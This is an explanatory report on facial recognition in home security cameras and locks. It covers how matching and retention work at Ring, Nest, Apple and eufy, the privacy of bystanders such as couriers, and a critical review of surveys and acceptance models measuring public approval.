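# Public acceptance of facial recognition in home security, and its privacy and surveillance trade-offs

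## How home cameras recognise faces and whose faces they scan

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify the person. In home security, it runs in video doorbells, indoor and outdoor cameras, and some door locks. A household that switches it on can open the front door without a key or get phone alerts that name visitors. Face detection is simpler and finds a face in an image without identifying the person.

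Face recognition reached ordinary home cameras only in about the last decade, and it is now cheap. Consumer Reports' *Facial Recognition Is Coming to Your Neighborhood Through Home Security Cameras* found a Wyze camera for $36, with recognition for another $4 a month. Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, did not offer the feature when that article appeared, but announced its own version, Familiar Faces, in 2025. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that November, Amazon (2025) called face recognition "a common feature in smart security cameras".

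Home cameras with facial recognition can identify far fewer people than the systems that police forces and large businesses use. Clearview AI, the best-known commercial system, searches billions of face images, many of them from the internet. A home camera searches only a small private library that the household builds, so it can report that the dog walker has arrived but, as Consumer Reports points out, cannot name a burglar.

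A household chooses its camera, but most of the people whose faces it scans had no say. This makes public acceptance harder to determine than for a product that affects only its buyer.

### One visit, step by step

For example, a friend called Chris might walk up to a house with a Ring doorbell. The owner has already switched on Familiar Faces and saved Chris's face under that name. Chris is therefore an enrolled person, someone whose face the system stores with a name.

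When the camera detects movement, software checks the video for a person and then for a face. If the person is too far away, badly lit or half turned from the lens, recognition stops there and the owner gets a plain "Person" alert. If the face is clear enough, the software finds its edges and crops the picture to it.

A neural network then turns the cropped picture into a face template, a list of numbers used for comparison. The template is often called a faceprint in lawsuits and by campaigners. Published systems commonly use 128 or 512 numbers. Their developers train the network on many photographs of each person, until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The list is useful only as a whole, and no single number stands for the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

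Next the software compares the new template with every template in the household's library. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two templates a and b is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of each list. The score is close to 1 when the lists have nearly the same pattern, and much lower when they do not.

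The system treats two faces as the same person when their score is above a match threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.60. Chris scores 0.78 against the stored template for Chris and 0.31 against the one for the owner's sister, so the software identifies the face as Chris. On a dark evening Chris might score only 0.55, and the system would fail to recognise an enrolled person, which is a false non-match. If Chris's brother came to the door and scored 0.62 against Chris's template, the system would identify him as Chris, which is a false match. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Ring's help page lists no setting for the threshold, so the company chooses it for the household.

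Ring's face recognition feature creates a searchable record of who came and when, although Ring presents it mainly as a better doorbell alert. When the camera recognises a visitor named Chris, for example, the owner's phone shows "Chris at Front Door". According to Ring's help page, *Familiar Faces*, the name also goes into the event history and the written descriptions that Ring can generate for each video. The owner can turn off alerts about Chris, but the recordings keep the name, and the owner can use a filter to find every video in which the camera recognised Chris.

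Ten minutes later, a courier nobody in the house has met brings a parcel. The software computes a template for the courier's face too and compares it with the whole library. No match passes the threshold, so the owner sees "New Face at Front Door".

A home camera with facial recognition has to scan strangers, such as couriers, as well as the people enrolled in it. The software can only tell whether someone is enrolled by making a template of their face and comparing it with the stored ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues as a main point of its case against Ring that the camera must take a faceprint of everyone who comes into view to look for a match. Reader's Digest describes the process in the same way. A face that is too far away or too poorly lit gives no usable template, but otherwise an owner cannot stop the camera scanning strangers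 without turning off recognition altogether.

Makers can choose what happens when a stranger's face, such as a courier's, matches no one on file. A system could delete the stranger's template immediately, but Ring keeps it and puts the face in a tab called New Faces, where the owner can type in a name.

### How long Ring keeps a face

Ring's Familiar Faces feature is off until the account owner turns it on, and it needs a paid plan or a trial. It works in the United States and Canada, except in a few places where Ring withholds it because of local law. The library holds up to 50 profiles. Ring stores the profiles and face data in the cloud, not on the doorbell.

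Ring deletes an unnamed face if the cameras do not recognise it again within 30 days. It deletes the whole library if the cameras recognise nobody for 180 days, whether or not the owner still pays for a subscription.

The deletion timers can restart, so face profiles may last much longer than the stated periods. A courier who calls every week restarts the 30 days at each recognised visit, so the unnamed profile can last as long as the delivery round does. A named profile has no timer of its own. Under Ring's rules, a plumber whom the owner names in January and never hires again can stay in the library for years, as long as the cameras recognise anyone at least once every 180 days. This probably explains why Markey wrote, in a 2026 follow-up letter to Amazon, that owners may keep face scans indefinitely. His description is accurate, and so is Ring's advertising of automatic deletion.

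Owners can also delete a profile by hand, and Ring then permanently removes it along with the face data and images linked to it. But if the person comes back, the camera adds them to the library again as a New Face.

### Recognition that unlocks the door

In Chris's case, a mistake would have been only a nuisance, because an owner who sees a wrong name on the phone can check the video. When the same comparison controls a lock, a false match lets the wrong person into the house, and a false non-match locks a resident out. A maker therefore has good reason to set a stricter threshold for a lock than for an alert, even if residents sometimes have to try twice.

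The Smart Lock E40 from eufy, a home security brand, combines a lock, a doorbell and a camera. It stores the faces of up to 50 family members on the device. A recognised face, a fingerprint or a PIN opens the door, but a face cannot lock it. The lock reads faces only from 1.3 to 3.3 feet away, according to eufy's *How to Use Facial Recognition Effectively*. If several people stand in front of it, it uses the largest face, which is normally the nearest, so eufy advises a parent carrying a baby to keep their own face in front. After locking, it waits five seconds before scanning again so that a resident who turns round to check the door does not unlock it.

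A lock also has to reject a photograph of a resident. SwitchBot's Lock Vision projects more than 20,000 points of infrared light onto the face to build a depth map, 9to5Mac (2026) reported, and a photograph lacks the depth of a real face. This lock, too, keeps its face data on the device.

Residents take part more willingly in a face lock's scans than in a doorbell camera's, because they enrol on purpose, walk up close and want the system to recognise them. But the lock can scan other people too. By default the E40 starts looking for a face as soon as anyone comes within range, which would include a courier leaning in to press the bell. Owners can instead choose a "Touch to Activate" setting, which makes the lock scan only people who touch it. That would be the preferred default for anyone who worries about bystanders, meaning the guests, couriers, neighbours and passers-by whom a home camera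 scans although they neither bought it nor control it.

Google sells the face recognition in its Nest cameras for alerts, but the alarm company ADT has also used it to help unlock doors and disarm alarms, according to 9to5Google's *Google Home will try to make Nest Cam 'Familiar Faces' more reliable*. The same article describes the feature as having been a mess for several years. Such problems are more tolerable in a doorbell alert than in a burglar alarm.

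### Nest, Apple and the meaning of "local"

Makers differ most in where they compare faces and where they store the templates. With cloud processing, the camera sends face data to the company's servers for matching. With local processing, the camera or a hub in the home does the matching without sending face data to those servers. Justin Brookman, technology policy director at Consumer Reports, considers cloud processing more worrying because the company then holds data that it could pass on. The choice makes less difference to a courier at the door, because both kinds of system scan the courier's face.

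Google's familiar face detection stores face data either on the camera or in the cloud, depending on the model. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, newer Nest cameras, which owners set up in the Google Home app, keep the data in their own memory. Older Nest cameras keep it in the cloud, as do the onn cameras that Walmart sells for use with Google's service.

The Nest library works much like Ring's. The app shows the owner an unfamiliar face and prompts them to say whether they know the person. All the Nest cameras in one home share a library, so a person identified at the back door will also be recognised at the front. Google doesn't list any timers like Ring's 30 and 180 days on that page, but its *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* warns that a library may disappear if the subscription runs out or the owner turns the feature off on every camera.

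*Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, 2026) reported on 24 June 2026 that Google planned to identify people by more than their faces. According to 9to5Google, Google would take clothing into account when a face was out of sight and automatically update face libraries with what it called the "most recent and accurate examples". Google has since introduced the feature, and states that it uses body size, clothing colour and other signals when a camera cannot see the face. Newer Nest cameras store these signals in their own memory with the face data.

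Clothes change from day to day, so the software presumably has to link a coat to a recent match of the wearer's face, though Google's help page does not explain how. It would have difficulty telling apart two children in the same school uniform. Using clothing for recognition also means that a bystander who looks down or pulls up a scarf can no longer count on staying anonymous in the recording.

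Apple's system matches faces in the home but stores the data for matching them in the cloud. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera sends its clip over an encrypted home connection to a hub, either an Apple TV or a HomePod speaker, which analyses the video and identifies the faces in it. The names and face images the hub uses are stored in iCloud, under encryption that Apple says it cannot undo. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* warns that if a home has more cameras than its hubs can handle, some clips will not be analysed.

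If the user agrees, Apple's system also adds faces to its library from the user's own photo collection, where many people have already named friends and relatives. A cousin in the user's wedding pictures can therefore be enrolled before ever visiting the house. Ring's and Google's help pages do not describe a similar feature.

Until recently Apple supplied this software for other companies' cameras. *Apple debuts the Apple Home Collection of smart devices* (Low, 2026) reports that Apple announced its own range on 13 October 2026, with LG and Schneider Electric as partners. LG makes the four cameras, including a video doorbell, and all four recognise familiar faces if the home has a hub. Apple said sales would begin in December 2026, with some products following in early 2027. The range's door lock opens by iPhone, Apple Watch, PIN or ordinary key. Apple lists no face unlocking for it, so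 recognition in this range serves only alerts and video.

### Who comes into view, and what they can control

The people Ring's feature would scan include friends and family, political canvassers, postal workers, delivery drivers, children selling cookies and perhaps some people on the pavement, according to an EFF list reposted in beSpacific's *The Legal Case Against Ring's Face Recognition Feature*. The table shows what Ring, Google and Apple let each group do, which varies a good deal.

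| Group | How the face gets into the system | What the person can control |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The camera collects it, or the owner adds it | Turns recognition on or off, names and deletes faces, chooses alerts, places the camera |
| Other residents | The camera collects it and the owner names it | Ring: shared users see names in alerts but manage nothing. Nest: home members can open and sort the library, except young children |
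| Guests | The first clear view creates an unnamed face, and the owner may add a name | Can ask the owner to delete it; the next visit creates a new one |
| Workers, such as couriers and cleaners | As for guests, but at many homes | Can ask each owner separately |
| Neighbours | Each time they pass close enough | Can ask the owner to turn the camera or narrow the area it watches |
| Passers-by | If they pass close enough | Almost nothing, since they rarely know that recognition is on |

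On Ring, residents who do not hold the account, such as a partner or an adult child, may get alerts about everyone else and still be unable to remove their own face. Google gives these residents more access, but this also lets a lodger who can use the home's app look through the faces of the owner's friends. Brookman told Consumer Reports that he could imagine "coercive and abusive applications" where a household tracks adults and children without their knowledge. LG's new indoor camera for Apple gives residents some privacy by tilting its lens down and stopping monitoring when the first member of the household comes home.

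Workers who visit homes meet more of these cameras than anyone else. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If only one door in fifty had recognition switched on, a driver making 150 stops would have their face scanned three times a day, each time by a different owner's camera. The makers expect owners to name such people. Google suggests "mail carrier" as a label for a face, and so does Apple's *iPad User Guide*. TP-Link's cameras match faces locally, and on the company's forum a customer replying to Solla-topee in *Local Facial Recognition* praised the feature and asked for more categories. The customer wanted to tag a yard worker and the family he brings along, apparently just to keep the list of faces organised.

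Ring asks owners to inform people whose faces they save, and warns that some laws require visitors' explicit consent. But Biometric Update reported in *Ring faces new scrutiny as lawmaker warns of biometric surveillance crisis* that Amazon neither notifies the people in front of the camera nor lets them agree or refuse. Anyone who wants their data deleted must ask each owner separately, as Markey complained, and must first find out which owners to ask. Eight people suing Google over its Nest cameras say they cannot establish which devices scanned them, or when.

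Owners can keep a camera and still limit how much it watches neighbours and passers-by. Apple's software, for example, lets the owner select the front path as the area to watch and leave out the pavement behind it. However, the owner has to think of doing this, and nobody on the pavement can see whether they have.

### Three meanings of acceptance

Researchers studying public acceptance of face recognition at home may be measuring approval, intention or actual use. Approval means judging a use acceptable, whoever owns the camera. Intention means saying you would buy the product or switch the feature on. Actual use means having it installed and running.

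Approving of facial recognition in home cameras, wanting to own it and using it often don't go together. Someone may think it reasonable for an elderly neighbour to have a doorbell that names callers, without wanting one themselves. Someone else may own a Ring camera capable of recognition but never have turned the feature on, so sales of capable cameras overstate use. Use does not prove approval either, because a resident may live with a system that a partner chose, and a tenant may walk past one that a landlord installed.

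Only the first measure, approval, covers bystanders. A courier can approve or disapprove of the doorbells on their round, but cannot intend to adopt them and does not use them in any ordinary sense. A survey that asks people whether they would buy a face-recognising doorbell gathers the views of possible owners. Even a courier who fills it in is answering about their own front door.

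## How many people accept face recognition at home

No one appears to have run an independent, nationally representative survey on whether people approve of face recognition at private homes. Some researchers and companies have asked Americans whether home cameras are acceptable, without mentioning face recognition. A market research firm asked people who planned to buy a camera whether they wanted it to recognise friends and family. Others have asked the public about face recognition in airports, shops and streets, where the camera belongs to a business or the state.

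Most people answer favourably in most of these surveys, but this doesn't show that they approve of a doorbell that identifies visitors by name. Someone may welcome a camera that films parcels on the porch and still object to one that keeps a template of the courier's face.

### Approval of home cameras

Most Americans who already have home security approve of home cameras, especially for watching parcels. U.S. News & World Report surveyed 1,200 US adults in August 2025. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *More Cameras, Fewer Fears* (2025), 90% accepted using cameras to monitor package deliveries, up from 75% in 2022. Over the same period, acceptance rose from 63% to 70% for monitoring the neighbourhood and from 49% to 64% for monitoring service providers in the home.

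CE Pro's *Home Security on the Rise* (2025) states that everyone in this sample had at least one home security measure in place. U.S. News weighted the answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct the balance of sexes or ages among respondents, but it can't supply the opinions of people who have no security measures. As a hypothetical example, if half of all adults had none and 60% of those would accept delivery cameras, the national figure would be 75%, not 90%. Neither article describes who answered in 2022, so a change in the sample could account for part of the rise.

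The two articles differ on what the 64% accepted. CE Pro's wording, monitoring "people in their home", makes the result much broader, because it would include guests, lodgers and children as well as service providers such as plumbers. The other article mentions only service providers, which is probably closer to the original question.

The 37% figure for privacy concerns is also ambiguous. SecurityInfoWatch reports it as the share who are concerned about privacy and possible data breaches, while CE Pro reports it as the share who count these among their top concerns when they bring a new security product into the home. If CE Pro's description is right, many of the other 63% could also be worried about privacy, but more worried about something else.

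Far more people express concern when the question is about artificial intelligence. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how the growing use of AI would affect their personal information. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that 71% expected their information to become less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. Pew's question did not mention home cameras, so the 71% is no better than the 37% as a measure of worry about doorbells. But a doorbell with face recognition is both a security device and an AI product, and people may well judge it more favourably when it is described as a security device.

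People who own smart home devices seem particularly relaxed about security devices. *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) compared five categories of device for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Users were most confident about security devices and thermostats, and saw voice assistants as the most problematic. This evidence is independent, but it again comes from people who live with the technology.

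CE Pro reports that 84% of respondents to the U.S. News survey would feel safer at home if their neighbours installed security cameras. Of those, 39%, or about a third of the whole sample, would feel "significantly safer". This result comes closer to a bystander's position, because a neighbour's camera may well film the person answering. However, U.S. News asked how safe people would feel, not whether they would mind being filmed, and neither article mentions a question about face recognition.

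### How many homes have a camera

Estimates of how many Americans have a video doorbell run from 18% to 56%, mostly because the surveys covered different groups of people. The 56% is from U.S. News, which also found that 62% had an outdoor camera. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports that Reviews.org, a product review site, surveyed 1,000 US adults and found a video doorbell in 39% of households, an outdoor camera in about a third and an indoor camera in 24%. Chance alone cannot explain the 17-point gap between the two surveys, because a result of 39% in a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way.

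The U.S. News figure is high because people without any home security were not in the sample. Two Consumer Reports surveys show how large this effect can be. For both, NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed a nationally representative panel. In May 2023, Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2023) found that 48% of adults had no home security system. Among those who did have one, 47% had a doorbell camera. As a share of all adults, that is about half as many:

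0.52 × 0.47 ≈ 0.24, or 24%

An article about this survey could therefore truthfully give either 47% or 24%. The same correction would turn the 56% from U.S. News into about 29%. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because U.S. News used a looser definition of home security that seems to have included guard dogs. Still, it is much closer than 56% to the result of Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2024) that December, in which 27% of all adults said they owned a video doorbell. The same share owned a smart security camera, and no doubt many people owned both.

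Surveying only homeowners also raises the figures. AHS, a home warranty company, surveyed 1,001 homeowners in September 2025 for its *Home Security Statistics* (2025), which reported in its headline that more than three in four had a camera. The survey excluded renters, who often need a landlord's permission to put anything on the front door.

The gap between Reviews.org's 39% and Consumer Reports' 27% is harder to explain, since both surveyed US adults. Doorbells have presumably spread since 2024, but in 2026 the market research firm Parks Associates also reported 27% of households with internet access, or about 33 million homes, in *Cameras at the Crossroads*. Wording may matter a little, because Consumer Reports asked people which devices they themselves owned, and someone whose partner bought the doorbell might leave it out. Recruitment may matter more. PetaPixel does not report how Reviews.org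 found its 1,000 people, and online volunteers tend to own more gadgets than the average person.

The lowest figure in these surveys, 18%, comes closest to counting people who have face recognition at home. Gottfried and colleagues first asked whether people had a doorbell of any kind, and 68% did. They then told the owners that AI lets some doorbells, such as certain Ring and Eufy models, alert the household when they "recognize a person or package", and asked whether theirs used AI. 27% of the owners said yes, which is 18% of all adults.

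The 18% may include cameras that can tell a person from a parcel but don't recognise faces. The true figure for face recognition is probably well below that, since Ring's doorbells, for instance, have the feature off by default. Some owners may also not know whether their doorbell uses AI, though only 4% of them chose "not sure".

### Interest in face recognition among camera buyers

The most direct figures on face recognition at home come from two white papers about the American market, which Parks Associates produced with Xailient in 2023 and 2024. Xailient sells face recognition software that runs on cameras and doorbells themselves.

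For the earlier paper, *Face Recognition and the Smart Home*, Parks Associates asked consumers which features of a video device were important to them. "The ability to identify known persons from strangers" was important to 76%, and detecting a stranger near the home to 86%.

A camera with face recognition does much the same thing for both features, but ten percentage points more people valued the one described as catching a stranger. Some of them may have pictured a simple alert about anyone in the garden at night, which needs no face recognition. Neither description, as printed in the paper, uses the words "face recognition" or mentions that the system stores data about visitors, so the 76% liked a service and may not have thought about how it works.

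It is also unclear who answered the question. The paper lists the features under the heading "Purchase Intentions", just after reporting that around 30% of internet households were very likely to buy a video doorbell or smart camera within a year. The press release, Parks Associates' *AI, including face recognition, can be a key differentiator* (2023), uses the broader term "consumers" in reporting that 86% considered at least one AI feature important to their purchase. If only likely buyers answered, the 76% applies to less than a third of internet households.

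The later paper, Parks Associates' *Video at the Door* (2024), identifies its respondents more clearly. Among people planning to buy a video doorbell, 84% wanted it to have "AI with facial recognition to identify family and friends"; the figure was 85% for those planning to buy a smart camera. Among people planning to buy a smart lock, 83% wanted it to open by face.

These answers measure interest among people who intend to buy, so they are weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. If about 30% of internet households intended to buy, as in the 2023 paper, 84% of them would be about 25% of all internet households. Parks has no figure for the remaining 70% of households. They aren't necessarily against face recognition, and some of them already had a camera.

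People also readily say they want a feature when they see it on a list. Among those planning to buy a lock, 93% wanted built-in video. The share who called a feature a "must have" is a stricter measure. About one in three said this of face recognition on doorbells and cameras, which by the same rough arithmetic is 10% of internet households. For locks, 33% called face unlocking a "must have" and 50% said the same of video. Most people who wanted face recognition would therefore have bought a product without it.

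Xailient stood to gain commercially from high acceptance figures. Its chief executive, Lars Oleson, praised the later paper in Parks Associates' press release *New white paper investigates video innovation and integration in home access control*, saying "Parks Associates helped us quantify that demand". Both papers also favour keeping face data on the device, which is what Xailient's software does. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, and Parks Associates also published some that were unfavourable to sellers. In the 2023 paper, 26% of consumers were hesitant to adopt technology because of data security concerns, and only 37% trusted the companies that have access to their personal data.

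The partnership probably had more influence on the choice of questions. A company that sells recognition software to camera makers needs to know what camera buyers want. It has less use for the opinions of couriers, or of neighbours whose faces are stored in someone else's library, and neither paper reports these opinions. The privacy worries in the papers are also about the respondents' own data: identity theft, hacked devices and companies selling their information.

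Consumer Reports runs representative surveys and doesn't sell cameras, but its questions on home security in 2023 and smart devices in 2024 didn't cover face recognition, so they can't serve as an independent check on these figures. The 2023 questions covered the type of security system and its parts, while the 2024 questions covered device ownership and how long makers should keep software up to date. The 2024 survey also asked victims of package theft what they had done to prevent another one, and 27% had installed a security camera and 25% a video doorbell. Their answers don't show whether they also wanted the cameras to identify visitors.

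### Approval of face recognition in public places

Pollsters have asked about face recognition in public places much more often than at home. The polls about public places are useful for comparison, but they don't measure opinions about home devices such as doorbells.

LVT, a Utah company that sells mobile camera towers to shops, campuses and cities, commissioned one of the larger recent polls, an online survey of 2,089 US adults that The Harris Poll ran on 23–25 March 2026. According to LVT's *Americans Have Safety Concerns and a Surveillance Opinion* (2026), 79% agreed that businesses may use face recognition to check people against a list of known violent offenders. A smaller majority, 60%, supported AI cameras in public places to detect suspicious behaviour before a crime, a use that doesn't require identifying anyone.

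In the same poll, 63% were concerned about face recognition. LVT's *The Balance of Public Safety and Data Privacy* describes the concern as "tracking ordinary citizens". TechBuzz (2026) says more specifically that people were concerned the technology could be used to track them if they went to a protest, a town hall meeting or a political rally. Majorities in both parties shared the concern (72% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans).

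At least 42% of the sample must have given both answers, because 79% and 63% add up to 142%. A large share of Americans therefore approve of face recognition when it is used to look for a violent criminal but worry about it when it might be used to look for them.

A home camera does not fit either description well, because it has no list of violent offenders to check and its owner is unlikely to be monitoring political rallies. It can, however, record when a friend, a cleaner or a neighbour came to the door, and LVT published no results about that use.

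Other polls have covered other uses of face recognition. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered US voters for *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 British adults by Face Int UK, a face recognition company. Security Magazine covered two older American polls, a 2019 Pew survey in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* and a 2020 poll in *Independent poll says 68% of Americans support facial recognition*. The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members include face recognition companies, commissioned the 2020 poll.

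| Use of face recognition | In favour | Country and year | Who ran or paid for the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | 81% | UK, 2026 | Face Int UK, reported by Tarre |
| Businesses looking for known violent offenders | 79% | US, 2026 | LVT |
| Police and security forces | 73% | UK, 2026 | Face Int UK, reported by Tarre |
| Entry to secured sites | 70% | UK, 2026 | Face Int UK, reported by Tarre |
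| Security at office buildings | 70% | US, 2020 | Security Industry Association, reported by Security Magazine |
| Police looking for threats in public spaces | 59% | US, 2019 | Pew, reported by Security Magazine |
| Face recognition in general | 48% | US, 2025 | Morning Consult |
| Social media companies | 37% | US, 2025 | Morning Consult |

Approval depends heavily on who is using the technology and why. In the 2019 Pew survey, only 36% trusted technology companies to use face recognition responsibly, and 18% trusted advertisers. Britain's Home Office surveyed a representative random sample of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). A majority supported police use, and support tended to be higher for investigating severe offences and in higher-risk places.

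It is hard to guess from these results where a doorbell would rank. A household is neither a police force nor a company, but Ring's system sends the face data to Amazon, a technology company. The usual purpose, finding out who rang the bell, is also much less serious than catching a violent criminal. The closest item in Morning Consult's results is face recognition on devices such as smartphones and tablets, which a majority of voters approved of. A phone normally scans the owner who set it up, so this is a fair comparison for a face lock that residents enrol in but a poor one for a camera that scans every caller.

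Americans seem to have grown somewhat more favourable to face recognition. Morning Consult asked voters the same general question in June 2019 and August 2025, and support rose from 42% to 48%. The camera maker Axis found a bigger shift when it asked people to compare their present feelings with those of five years ago. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Public Comfort With Video Surveillance Grows, But Privacy Expectations Remain High*, 58% reported being at least slightly more comfortable with video surveillance, and 11% less. Axis asked about cameras in general, which may explain part of the difference. People are also poor at remembering their old opinions, so Morning Consult's repeated question is better evidence of change.

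### How wording and sponsorship move the answers

Adding a few words to a question can change people's answers, even among the same people. In a 2019 poll of US internet users by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, 26% wanted the government to strictly limit face recognition. When the question added that the limits would come at the expense of public safety, support fell to 18%, according to Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*. Mentioning false matches or data breaches might have raised support instead.

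The words "known violent offenders" probably had a similar effect in the LVT poll. They imply that the list is right and that everyone on it is dangerous. Fewer respondents would presumably have agreed if the question had been about people whom a shop suspects of stealing.

Survey results on home cameras differ most between a question about recognising friends and one about sharing face data. Parks Associates found that 84% of people planning to buy a doorbell wanted its camera to identify family and friends. In a 2022 survey for the insurance marketplace Policygenius, 77% of Americans said they would not install a doorbell camera that shares face recognition data in return for a discount (PropertyCasualty360, *Policyholders are becoming more weary of data sharing, Policygenius reports*, 2022). These results are compatible because Parks asked prospective buyers about a benefit, while Policygenius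 asked a wider group about giving data away. A person could want to see visitors' names on their phone and still refuse to share the face data with an insurer.

The effect of a sponsor is harder to isolate, because sponsors rarely ask the same question as independent pollsters. Police use is one of the few subjects that allow a rough comparison. In the Security Industry Association's poll, 66% considered police use of face recognition appropriate. In Pew's survey a year earlier, 59% accepted police use of it to assess threats in public spaces. The seven-point difference is modest, and the different wording could explain all of it. The association is a trade body, but the magazine's headline called its poll "independent".

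A survey's sponsor can influence the result more by choosing the subject than by slanting the wording. Camera companies and their partners have asked about violent offenders, suspicious behaviour and recognising one's own family, and found large majorities in favour each time. To measure acceptance of face recognition at home, a pollster would need to ask a random sample about a camera at their own door and about one at somebody else's that stores their face when they ring the bell. Comparing the answers would show whether people who approve of scanning visitors also accept being scanned.

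## How people weigh usefulness against privacy risk

Researchers mostly use two models to explain why people want a camera to recognise their friends and what would put them off. The technology acceptance model predicts whether people intend to use a product from how useful and easy to use they believe it is. The privacy calculus describes giving up personal data as a trade in which people weigh the expected benefits against the expected risks. Studies of face recognition often draw on both.

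### Two models of acceptance

Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, published the technology acceptance model in 1989 to explain why people took up workplace software such as email. He defined perceived usefulness as the belief that a system would improve a person's job performance, and perceived ease of use as the belief that using it would take little effort. People don't buy doorbells to improve their job performance, so researchers who apply the model to homes have to ask about benefits such as convenience or safety instead.

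In this model, ease of use affects people's intention to use a face lock in two ways. They may want the lock simply because it takes no effort, and they may also find it more useful for that reason, since a lock that needs several attempts to recognize someone doesn't save time.

Davis's model has no place for privacy, which probably mattered little for an office email program. The privacy calculus supplies the missing part. In its simplest form,

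net value of sharing = expected benefits − expected risks

and people share their data when the result is above zero. Researchers rarely do this subtraction. They ask about benefits and risks separately, then estimate how closely each goes with people's intention to use the product.

People weigh the privacy risks they expect, which may differ from the real ones. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, describe a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues that compared users' beliefs about smart devices with what the devices did. About 30% wrongly believed that their devices did not collect personal information such as their name or date of birth. However, 58% were too pessimistic about data storage, believing that their device kept their data forever when it discarded the data after a time.

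Offering privacy controls can also make a smart home service less attractive. In an experiment by Kim and Choi, the controls lowered the benefits that people perceived and raised the perceived costs, perhaps because they reminded people of risks they had not been thinking about.

### How questionnaire answers become coefficients

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in detail in *Research on Face Recognition and Privacy in China*. In May and June 2020, they collected 518 valid questionnaires from users of face recognition, recruited through WeChat, QQ and other channels. The questions covered face recognition in general, not home cameras. Respondents rated 21 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

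Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they ask people to respond to several statements about it and analyse the answers with a structural equation model. One of the model's two parts treats the answers to related statements as signs of a single underlying attitude and estimates how closely each answer follows it. For the three statements about usefulness, these estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

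The other part links the attitudes to each other. The researchers decide which attitude may affect which, and draw each link as an arrow. Software then finds the set of numbers, one per arrow, that best reproduces the pattern of correlations in the answers. These numbers are the path coefficients. For Liu and colleagues' data they give

willingness = 0.554 × trust + 0.435 × usefulness + 0.019 × ease − 0.042 × concern − 0.094 × risk + error

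Each attitude in the equation is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average. The last term is the part of a person's willingness that the five attitudes don't predict.

Suppose two people have the same scores for usefulness, ease, concern and risk, but one trusts face recognition more by one standard deviation. The coefficient for trust is 0.554, so the model predicts that this person's willingness to use it will be 0.554 standard deviations higher. In these data, a standard deviation was about 0.70 points for trust and 0.74 points for willingness. So 0.70 points more trust goes with about 0.554 × 0.74 ≈ 0.41 points more willingness, which is a substantial difference on a scale from 1 to 5.

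| Attitude | One of the statements | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I believe that the face recognition platform can protect my privacy" | 0.554 | Yes |
| Perceived usefulness | "I feel face recognition can help me save time" | 0.435 | Yes |
| Perceived ease of use | "It is easy for me to use face recognition" | 0.019 | No |
| Privacy concern | "It is risky to provide face information in the big data environment" | −0.042 | No |
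| Perceived risk | "I am worried that another person is misusing my face information" | −0.094 | No |

Liu and colleagues call their outcome "actual use", but the four statements that measure it include "I would like to use face recognition" and "I will always use face recognition". These express intention, so the equation above calls the outcome "willingness".

Ease of use mattered a good deal in this survey, almost entirely because people who found face recognition easy to use also found it useful. Its direct effect on willingness was very small, with a coefficient of 0.019. But ease of use had a strong effect on usefulness (0.664), which in turn affected willingness (0.435), giving an indirect effect of 0.664 × 0.435 ≈ 0.29.

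Liu and colleagues interpret the two small privacy coefficients as a "privacy paradox", in which people worry about their data but share it anyway. Respondents did worry, with 86% regarding face information as private and an average score of 4.07 out of 5 for perceived risk, compared with 3.03 for trust.

But privacy probably mattered more than those coefficients suggest. Three of the five statements about trust, including the one in the table, are about privacy protection. People who expect companies to leak face data will tend to disagree with those statements, so the effect appears under trust, which has the largest coefficient. The statements about concern and risk also overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. On its own, each had a weak but statistically significant negative correlation with willingness, of about −0.16.

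The sample also limits the result. Nearly three quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 25, and every respondent already used face recognition. The sample therefore excluded people whose privacy concerns had kept them from using it at all, and concern should have the largest effect on those people.

The model also cannot establish that trust makes people willing to use facial recognition. People may use it because they trust it, or they may come to trust it because they use it every day and nothing has gone wrong. The researchers assumed that trust leads to willingness, and a one-time questionnaire cannot test that assumption.

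### System quality and social influence at home

There is much less research of this kind on face recognition at home. The closest study, *User Behavior Assessment Towards Biometric Facial Recognition System* (Hizam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 475 people online about their intention to use such a system at home. It added two predictors to the technology acceptance model. One was perceived system quality, which usually means how reliable and responsive people believe a system to be. The other was social influence, which usually means how far they feel that people who matter to them want them to use it.

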